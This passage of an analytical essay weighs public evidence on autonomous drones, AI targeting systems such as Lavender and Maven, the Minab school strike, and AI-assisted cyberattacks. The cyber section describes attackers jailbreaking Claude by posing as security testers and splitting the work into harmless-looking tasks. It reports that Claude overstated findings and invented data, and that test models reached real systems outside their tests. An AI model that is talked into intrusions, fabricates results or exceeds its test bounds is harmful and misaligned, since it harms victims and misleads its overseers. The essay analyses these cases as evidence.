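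Reports that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help were already public in 2023, and New Scientist's article referred to them. The main new claim in June 2026 was that such drones had killed soldiers.

### The earlier claim from Libya

A similar claim had come out of Libya five years earlier. In March 2021 a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council described how the Tripoli government's forces had attacked retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability and needed no data link to an operator. Many newspapers took this to mean that a robot had hunted down and killed people by itself for the first time.

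The panel had not said that. It didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or show that the drones were choosing their own targets during the attack. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each strike. The Kargu-2 may well have been capable of more than its maker admitted, but the public evidence doesn't establish how it was used.

Kokhanovskyy's claim is stronger in one respect, because he says the operators deliberately gave the drones full control. But it is still mainly one man's account. Outsiders have no recovered computer to examine in either case.

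### What the Nvidia computer showed

After the July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the terrain images and target-recognition code on the drone's computer. According to Meduza, the drone that killed three people was one of about six flying together, none of which was sending radio signals.

Investigators think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked out the propane tanks there. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them. It killed people but missed its apparent target, so the attack is strong evidence that Russia was willing to use the system but rather weak evidence that the system worked.

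A person had chosen the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there, whereas the ten quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's test were supposed to attack anything they found in their part of the front. Newspapers called both systems "fully autonomous", but a weapon that can find propane tanks at a known petrol station may be useless for finding soldiers in a wood.

| | Libya, 2020 | Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
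|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | UN panel of experts | A drone maker who was not present | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
| Evidence that software chose the target | The panel's description of the weapon | The drone maker's account | No antenna, no radio signals, and code for recognising targets |
| Evidence of deaths | None linked to a particular drone | Later flights over the area | Three named victims |
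| Time before the public learned of it | About a year | About two years, perhaps three | Seven weeks |

Zaporizhzhia has the strongest physical evidence of the three, although Ukrainian officials controlled most of it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and cameras. A Jetson can also do ordinary terminal guidance, so its presence doesn't prove what software was running. The missing antenna is stronger evidence, because without a link no pilot could have picked out the tanks during the flight. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Bondar called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia was testing autonomous targeting.

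Recovered computers can sometimes show that a weapon did not come from an old stockpile, although a few of them cannot show how many such drones Russia has. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. The Orin was marked as made in March 2025, so Russia must have fitted it more than three years after the full-scale invasion began.

The Zaporizhzhia strike should not have come as a complete surprise. In the June 2025 paper where it said the AI revolution had not arrived, the Institute for the Study of War also described a Russian drone with a Jetson module that navigated by terrain, selected its own targets and didn't need an operator to approve a strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. In 2025, a Ukrainian general made a similar claim about another Russian drone, according to Tom's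 Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Both accounts were public more than half a year before the strike, but they were unproven and came from, or relied on, people on one side of the war.

By December Russia was using drones with onboard target selection against Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that jamming was forcing the drones to choose targets with their own systems. In *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, he said that some kept searching for as long as they had fuel, while others were programmed to strike anywhere. Drones that strike anywhere don't need software that can recognise a target, so damage across a city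 is weak evidence of good autonomous targeting.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia began working on autonomous guidance in 2023 and that some systems run on a computer costing about $100. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using the daytime attacks to calibrate its guidance software and checking the results in videos that civilians post online. If he is right, Russia is still developing the technology by using it, and the civilians who post the videos are unintentionally supplying some of the test data.

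### What was secret and what was new

The secrets in this history were mostly particular events and technical details. The public didn't know about Kokhanovskyy's test. Ukraine later said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, which the public hadn't known either. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since acknowledged that Ukraine was also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Both armies had reason to protect their code. Bondar found that rivals could copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption made its software much harder to copy.

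The general idea of full autonomy and most of the parts were public throughout. Anyone could buy the small computers, and Ukrainian engineers built on open-source image recognition software. Whether a cheap drone could choose targets reliably in combat remained unproven. As of December 2026 there is still no good public evidence that it can, though there is evidence that both sides have tried.

The armies developed the rest during the war. They had to make target lock work with cheap cameras, train it on combat footage and produce it in large numbers, while the enemy kept adapting. For example, after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb damaged Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025, Russia put tyres and new paint on its aircraft so that they would look less like the images in a drone's memory. Engineers could not have prepared for all of this before the war, because some of the problems arose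 from the enemy's responses to their weapons.

Terminal guidance therefore strongly supports Ryan's account of wartime learning. If Russia or Ukraine had been hiding a finished version, it would probably have worked fairly well when it first appeared. Instead, it began with a Lancet hitting a pile of debris, one manufacturer still called it "raw" in 2025, and it became common in 2026. Axelrod and Iliev's formula gives a reason for using such a system openly. In a war for survival, the stakes are high every day and an enemy may find a countermeasure at any time, so there is little to gain from holding back guidance that works.

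Full autonomy also supports this view, but less clearly. The weapons appear to have come out of the war, but at least one test stayed hidden for two years or more, so a capability developed in wartime can evidently still be kept secret. Full autonomy is also unusually easy to conceal, because a drone with no link to an operator sends back no video for anyone to post, and its computer often doesn't survive the explosion.

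In mid-2025, the speed of improvement would have been a better guide for forecasters than the number of AI drones in service. A forecaster persuaded by Ryan would have correctly expected terminal guidance to spread quickly once it was reliable. The Zaporizhzhia strike should then have made that forecaster much more confident that Russia would let software choose targets in a city, but only slightly more confident that a large secret arsenal existed.

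This evidence still comes from two armies that have been fighting since 2022 and use whatever works. It can't show how much the United States or China has developed in peacetime but not yet had a reason to use.

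## AI targeting in Gaza and Iran: peacetime claims tested in war

The United States practised with an AI targeting system for years before it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and much of that practice was public. Unlike the war in Ukraine, the Iran war therefore lets us compare what an army said its AI could do with what happened when it used the AI on a large scale. In Israel's war in Gaza, by contrast, the best-known system became public only after intelligence officers talked to a journalist.

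### How software proposes a target

A targeting support system helps people decide what to attack, and ordinary aircraft, missiles and artillery then carry out the strike. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

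The software puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Image-recognition models search the pictures for likely targets and draw a yellow box around each. A person checks the label and selects a target. Another algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and time. Once someone approves the strike, the software passes on the order and shows the result.

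Errors can occur at any step. An image model may misclassify a bus as a missile launcher, or an old file may describe a building as it was ten years ago. A human reviewer can catch either error, but only with enough time and some information besides what is on the screen.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system marked people instead of objects. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and Local Call, that the army used the system to list suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible bombing targets. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. +972 reported that the army let officers adopt these lists without requiring a thorough check.

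The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine identified only by initials. Common Dreams notes that all six were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Outsiders can't question the officers or see the lists, but they are a better source than one drone maker describing a test he didn't attend.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI but said the output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The magazine reported that the human check was often "a rubber stamp" lasting as little as 20 seconds, and that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Both accounts could be literally true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made the decision, though perhaps using only information the software supplied.

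At 20 seconds per name, ten officers working continuously could check all 37,000 names in about 21 hours. Ten-minute checks would take them almost 26 days. Much of the speed therefore came from the army's decision about how carefully to check, and it could have decided differently with the same software.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That rate comes closer than the other figures to measuring the AI's ability, but it would be more informative alongside the error rate of Israeli analysts working without Lavender. It was the army that decided to bomb people based on a list with that many mistakes.

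Before the Lavender story, a well-informed reader could have guessed that Israel was using AI to list people. In 2021 a "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book in English about combining human and artificial intelligence, and Abraham identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. Four months before the Lavender story, +972 described the Gospel, a system that picks out buildings to bomb. But the reader could not have learned from the book's subject or the Gospel's existence how many mistakes the army would accept.

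### What was public about Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and Google withdrew from it the following year after employees protested. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for American strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first time the US military publicly said it had used such algorithms for individual strikes.

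In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding, choosing and firing on targets, progressing from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reported that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

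Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, but left out details of the system because the military was still using it. Readers had to take the comparison largely on trust. The army also had reasons to advertise the result, since an impressive capability can deter rivals and attract funding.

Replacing 2,000 people with 20 also leaves far less human time for each target. How much this matters depends on what the 2,000 were doing. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such software people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, three times what 20 people could do even if they did nothing else. Cukor was speaking loosely, but if he was roughly right, the cut mostly removed time spent collecting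 data, though it also removed some human analysis.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, so these figures may be out of date. They also cover only the identification of objects in images, and a model could identify every building correctly without detecting that one had become a school.

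Forecasters also had good evidence that Maven had spread beyond exercises. In August 2024, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that General Michael Kurilla, who had championed AI at the 18th Airborne, brought elements of Maven to Central Command when he took charge there. By May 2025, Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling on Palantir's contract had passed $1 billion. Anyone following these reports would have expected Central Command to use Maven in a war with Iran.

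### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Airwars found that more targets were attacked in the opening days than at the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

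These strike counts also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how large an attack the president ordered. Many of the targets may have been ready beforehand. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists the United States has built up over decades. Maven could help officers match those sites to weapons very quickly on the first day, but people had found at least some of them long before.

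Other figures also suggest the software was not the only limit. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* estimated that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the first day's strikes were only ten times the old maximum. The official may have exaggerated, or the military may have run short of something, such as aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets.

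The pace then fell to just over 400 targets a day for the rest of the month. In July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told officials in Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Faster software could have done little to fix that shortage. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

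| Figure | What it mainly measures | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked 37,000 people | AI capability and accepted error | The army could lengthen the list by accepting weaker evidence |
| 20 seconds per check | Accepted error | Commanders decide how long a check should take |
| Lavender was wrong 10% of the time | AI capability | Using the list anyway was a human decision |
| 20 people matched more than 2,000 | AI capability | The targets were practice targets |
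| Maven identified 60% of objects correctly | AI capability | The data date from 2024 or earlier |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Aircraft and munitions, with help from AI | People had listed many fixed sites in advance |
| 13,000 targets in a month | Aircraft and munitions, with help from AI | The daily rate fell after the first day |

None of these figures gives the share of American strikes that hit the wrong place.

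### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a fence had separated the two since about 2016.

The first explanation in the press was human error. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Similar errors had happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA gave the military wrong information based partly on outdated maps.

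Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argued that AI might have prevented the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have found the school. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new images, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

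In September a Bloomberg investigation gave AI a larger part. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it for a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described three failures:

- **Old intelligence.** An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database.
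- **Staff cuts.** No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.
- **Over-reliance on AI.** Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some expected it to flag out-of-date information. It didn't flag the problem at Minab.

This evidence doesn't fully support the newsletter's headline, because AI was one of three causes and the bad information existed before anyone used Maven.

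Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that Palantir could have built such a check sooner if its customer had asked for one, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor, "Militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools".

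The early and later accounts agree that the underlying information was wrong. They differ mainly on whether people checked less carefully because they trusted the software. Accounts also differ on how the school became a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, whereas Albergotti's sources thought it probably came from Central Command's existing list. Both could be right if Maven recommended a site that was already on the list.

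The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing the findings of its investigation. An officer submitted an initial version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but as with Lavender, we still wouldn't know how much that person checked.

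The staff cuts were a choice unrelated to what AI could do. ProPublica reports that Central Command's ten-person team for reducing civilian harm shrank to one, although "a handful" of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. A former member of the Pentagon's civilian-protection office also said it was well known there that the no-strike list was out of date. A better image model alone would not have fixed either problem.

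We can't calculate an error rate from one school among 1,000 targets. If it was the only mistake, 0.1% of the first day's targets were wrong, a low rate despite the terrible result. There may have been many others. The strike shows that the checks could fail badly, but without a count of mistakes we can't tell whether Maven made them more or less common per target. Even if the rate stayed the same, ten times as many strikes would mean ten times as many mistakes.

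### What Claude did

Anthropic's Claude has supplied the language-model functions in Maven, which let analysts summarise documents and ask questions in ordinary language. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified government networks, so its presence was not secret. The details of its use came out mainly through press reports, some of them during a public dispute in early 2026. In that dispute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "any lawful use" and wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

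Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran conflict differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times account is more specific and fits better with what CSIS found about the system. The Decoder account may credit Claude with everything Maven produced.

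Outsiders can't easily check either account, because Maven runs on classified networks. Neither account establishes whether Claude had any part in the Minab strike.

### Which claims held up

The war confirmed that the United States could plan strikes much faster than before. Someone who had read about Scarlet Dragon in 2024 and knew that Central Command had Maven could reasonably have predicted a first day of strikes this large if the president ordered a major attack. The thousand targets should have changed that person's view of military AI only slightly. People who had not followed the exercises were surprised because they had missed information that was already public.

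The claim that 20 people can replace 2,000 is still untested in public. Nobody has published how many people worked on the first day's targets, and analysts in several agencies helped prepare them. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is also untested, since 1,000 strikes in a day is a much slower rate and excludes the targets that people rejected. There is also little public evidence of how well Maven finds hidden enemies, as opposed to fixed targets such as naval bases. One Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

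Rozouvan also reports, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that once a person approves a target, Palantir's software can automatically connect the sensor to the weapon that fires. This capability has so far appeared only in trials, but the exercises predicted Maven's speed well, so it is reasonable to expect it to work quickly in war too.

The war undercut the claim that AI can make targeting faster without making it less careful. Kurilla had praised the exercises for improving both "speed and precision", and CSIS still maintained after the war began that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That may be possible with enough reviewers and current data. The Pentagon went to war with fewer civilian-harm specialists and old data, and some of its staff counted on the software to detect what was out of date. The Israeli officers'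 accounts of Lavender are stronger evidence on this point than Minab, because they describe routine practice rather than a single strike.

Forecasters could not have foreseen this from Scarlet Dragon's published results, which described how fast a small team could work but not how often it missed a faulty record. Organisers could measure that in an exercise by slipping outdated records into the target list, setting the pace of a real opening day and counting how many of those records the reviewers caught. Without such results, forecasters can estimate a targeting system's speed from its exercises, but they should allow for a wide range of error rates and use staffing and rules of engagement to narrow it.

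## Cyber operations: are the attacks that get caught a fair sample?

The public's knowledge of AI in cyberattacks comes largely from attackers who failed to stay hidden. Criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, but most other hackers want to avoid notice. A missile leaves rubble that reporters can visit, whereas a spy who copies files from a company's network leaves the originals in place, and the company may never notice.

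### How an attack reaches the public record

An attack becomes public evidence about AI only if someone detects it, investigators work out who did it and whether AI helped, and someone who knows the answer publishes it. Skilled attackers are harder to detect and leave fewer clues about who they are. They also tend to target governments and large companies, which often have reasons to keep quiet about a breach.

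Suppose hackers carry out 100 attacks in a year. Criminals using common tools launch 80 noisy ones, and victims detect half of them. Skilled teams launch 20 quiet ones, and victims detect one in twenty. Even if victims publish everything they detect, the public hears about 40 noisy attacks and one quiet one. Quiet attacks are 20% of the total but only about 2% of the public record.

| Scenario | Noisy attacks | Quiet attacks | Attacks the public hears about |
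|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 20 | 41 |
| Noisy attacks double | 160 | 20 | 81 |
| Quiet attacks double | 80 | 40 | 42 |

Suppose there are 20 quiet attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of being discovered. If the number of quiet attacks doubles, the record of known attacks grows by one case on average, which nobody would notice. There is also a 36% chance that none of the original 20 would be discovered.

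We could correct the record if we knew the detection rates. One detected quiet attack implies about 20 in total if victims detect 5% of them, and about 100 if they detect 1%. But the record would look the same in both cases, so we can't work out the rate from it. Someone would have to see the tools or attacks that were never caught.

The record can also overstate the role of AI. A company that has been attacked may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than its own poor security, and firms that sell defences benefit when AI is blamed.

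### A stolen toolkit

The public has occasionally seen a large part of a skilled attacker's toolkit. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had tools from a hacking team that most experts believe belongs to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 the group published a set of tools for breaking into Windows computers.

These tools relied on eight flaws in Windows. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, says file dates suggest that someone stole the tools in 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had fixed three of the flaws by then. It fixed a fourth in 2014, after someone discovered attackers using it, and the other four only in early 2017, when the NSA disclosed them to the company. The security firm Rapid7 (2017) notes that those last fixes came a month before the leak.

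Four of the five flaws that were secret at the time of the theft stayed out of the public record for at least three more years, and perhaps for five. Someone who had studied only published attacks would have known about one of the five. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, these secrets had high persistence.

Schneier wrote that nobody else had discovered the four flaws, but a commenter replied that we know only that nobody else had announced them. Other governments could have found the same flaws and used them just as secretly. If so, the record was missing their attacks as well as the NSA's.

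But some of the tools in the collection dated back to 2008 and relied on flaws for which fixes had long been available, according to Trend Micro's *Shadow Brokers Leaks Hacking Tools*. The NSA presumably kept them because many organisations are slow to install updates. Even a very capable attacker has little reason to use a valuable secret exploit on a target that an old tool can break into.

Later in 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack exploited one of the four flaws, as CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* recounts. The first attack the public could connect with this flaw therefore came years after the NSA found it.

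This collection came from only one agency, and it may be incomplete because the thieves chose what to publish. It shows how long skilled attackers' secrets can last, but because it predates modern AI, it can't show how many secrets AI has since helped anyone find.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-known AI cyberattack, a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

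People chose the targets, and Claude then surveyed each network, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted through any data it obtained. The attackers got around Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. This saved a great deal of labour, but people still made the decisions on which everything else depended, and they had built the system that gave Claude its tasks. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Claude could have run 80–90% of the campaign alone.

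Claude also made mistakes that a human hacker would be unlikely to make. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have login details that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

The tools were mostly free programs that security testers use every day. The attackers mainly added software that connected those programs to Claude. So the campaign revealed a new way of organising the work, but few new hacking techniques.

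When the report came out, several security researchers complained that it gave them almost nothing to check. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that security firms usually share so that others can search their own networks. It may have had innocent reasons, since victims often want privacy and an attack that uses common tools leaves few distinctive traces. Still, the public has only Anthropic's account of how much Claude did and how many attacks succeeded.

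A dramatic story about Claude's abilities could help Anthropic sell it, and stopping the campaign made the company look vigilant. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude fell for a fairly simple deception and then misled its own users, which the company had little obvious reason to invent. I would be surprised if the campaign were fictitious, but I am less confident in the 80–90% figure.

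Anthropic found the campaign through the attackers' requests to Claude, which it could see because Claude runs on its own service. At the peak, those requests arrived several times a second. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a victim raised the alarm. A group that sent requests more slowly might have escaped notice, and Anthropic would have seen nothing if the attackers had run an open model on their own computers.

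Later reports cover many more cases. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. But that report had a broader scope, and Anthropic had improved its detection after the 2025 campaign, so we can't use the longer list to measure how much faster misuse was growing.

### What government tests showed for the same period

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published a month after Anthropic's account, provides test results to compare with it. The report is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which need less than a year of experience. Two years later they completed 50%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level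 tasks, which typically take a person more than ten years to learn.

AISI also measured the length of tasks models could complete, using the time an expert would need. The length at which models succeeded in half of their attempts rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

Models did much worse at attacks with several stages. AISI built a "cyber range", a network of computers that imitates a real target, and tested models on the first three of its nine goals. Models reached the easiest of the three increasingly often but rarely reached the other two. This seems hard to reconcile with a campaign in which Claude helped to break into large organisations.

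Part of the explanation is that the attackers could accept a high failure rate. A model that gets into 15% of networks would look weak in a test, but a spy using it on 30 networks would expect to get into four or five. People also stepped in between stages, and the attackers had built software to keep track of progress. AISI found that two weeks spent improving such software raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points, and it warned that its results might understate what models could do.

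The tests and the campaign therefore agree fairly well. Someone who knew AISI's results beforehand would have been somewhat surprised that a state was already using AI on this scale, but much less surprised that a model could do the individual tasks.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, officials began to see AI in much more ordinary attacks, though they were slow to notice the increase. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still hadn't seen one on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

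These statements could both be true, because attacks could have risen by less than the number of repaired flaws. But they suggest that even a national cyber agency may need two months or more to recognise a trend. A forecaster who took the September statement as evidence that attackers weren't adopting AI would have been wrong just as the increase was starting. This is one reason to correct recent counts for late reports.

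*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers were using software built to test an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency thought that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

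The NCSC also said that these attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, so its evidence comes mostly from the kind of attack it is most likely to hear about. The agency can say with some confidence that ordinary attackers are using AI to exploit old weaknesses, but it has much less basis for saying what the best attackers are doing.

**Japan's breach reports** rose even more sharply. Companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovery. The privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily average therefore rose fivefold, from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

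Attacks probably rose by less than that, because a single attack on a cloud provider can force many of its customers to file reports. On 13 November, an attack on one Japanese company's service led to data breaches at about 2,200 others, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. But the regulator's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some attacks.

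The figures don't show how many of the attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* says only that people think many did. That is plausible given what the NCSC saw in the same months, but a breach report records what leaked, and the victim may not know how the attacker worked.

**The PHP flaws** became public because defenders found them. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

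Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but not the mass exploitation that had been feared. This was partly because many sites had time to install the fix. A quiet attacker would have avoided the decoys if possible, so the lack of reports can't rule out a few careful intrusions.

We also don't know whether someone had found the PHP flaws earlier and kept them secret, as the NSA did with its four Windows flaws. If AI audits keep finding such flaws, they won't stay secret as long, and people who hold them will have more reason to use them soon. But the NCSC found no previously unknown flaws in the autumn attacks, which suggests that none of the attackers were rushing to use such secrets.

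### A new capability or the spread of an old one

The autumn attacks mostly showed that known capabilities had spread. The PHP audits required a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, and NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* had already described Claude Mythos Preview doing this. The attacks the NCSC saw required a model that could work through the familiar stages of an intrusion, an ability Anthropic had reported a year before.

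The timing also fits. AISI estimated in its trends report that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If Claude could support the Chinese campaign in September 2025, comparable open models should have appeared between January and May 2026. Criminals then needed time to find or build the surrounding software and learn to use it, so a forecaster could have expected an increase in roughly the second half of 2026.

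In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that the threat over the next two years would come from improvements to existing methods. In a later assessment covering the period to 2027, it judged that AI tools were highly likely to give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks. The agency was right about the direction, but it did not specify in either assessment which month the attacks would surge.

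AI may be capable of more advanced attacks than these. Attackers use whatever works, and old weaknesses still often work. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. A model that could find an entirely new flaw might have used the same methods.

The clearest sign of new capability that autumn came from a test. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI cyber range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in all 23 completed runs. An earlier OpenAI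 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports a median cost of success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also saw the models form and test their own hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Someone who followed only the attacks would have concluded that AI was making old methods cheaper and missed this change.

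The test has important limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the result. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. No security team was watching the network, so the test shows that the models could get in but not whether they could do so unnoticed. The attacks outsiders hear about are mostly easy to detect, so they provide little evidence about stealth either.

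The NCSC expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027, and warns that future attack software may be designed for stealth. Stealthier attacks could make the public record misleading. In the example of 100 attacks, if better software let half of the 80 noisy attackers become quiet, victims would detect 20 of the 40 noisy attacks and 3 of the 60 quiet ones. The public would hear about 23 attacks instead of 41 and might think attacks had fallen by nearly half, when the total had not changed and the number of quiet attacks had tripled.

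## The cryptography warning of December 2026

Between 2 and 5 December 2026, the public learned that Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in internet cryptography. The news came from a series of official statements rather than from someone catching an attacker. The people who issued them knew much more than they revealed, so outsiders had to judge how bad the weaknesses were from the wording and from what companies and governments did next.

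### The cryptography at risk

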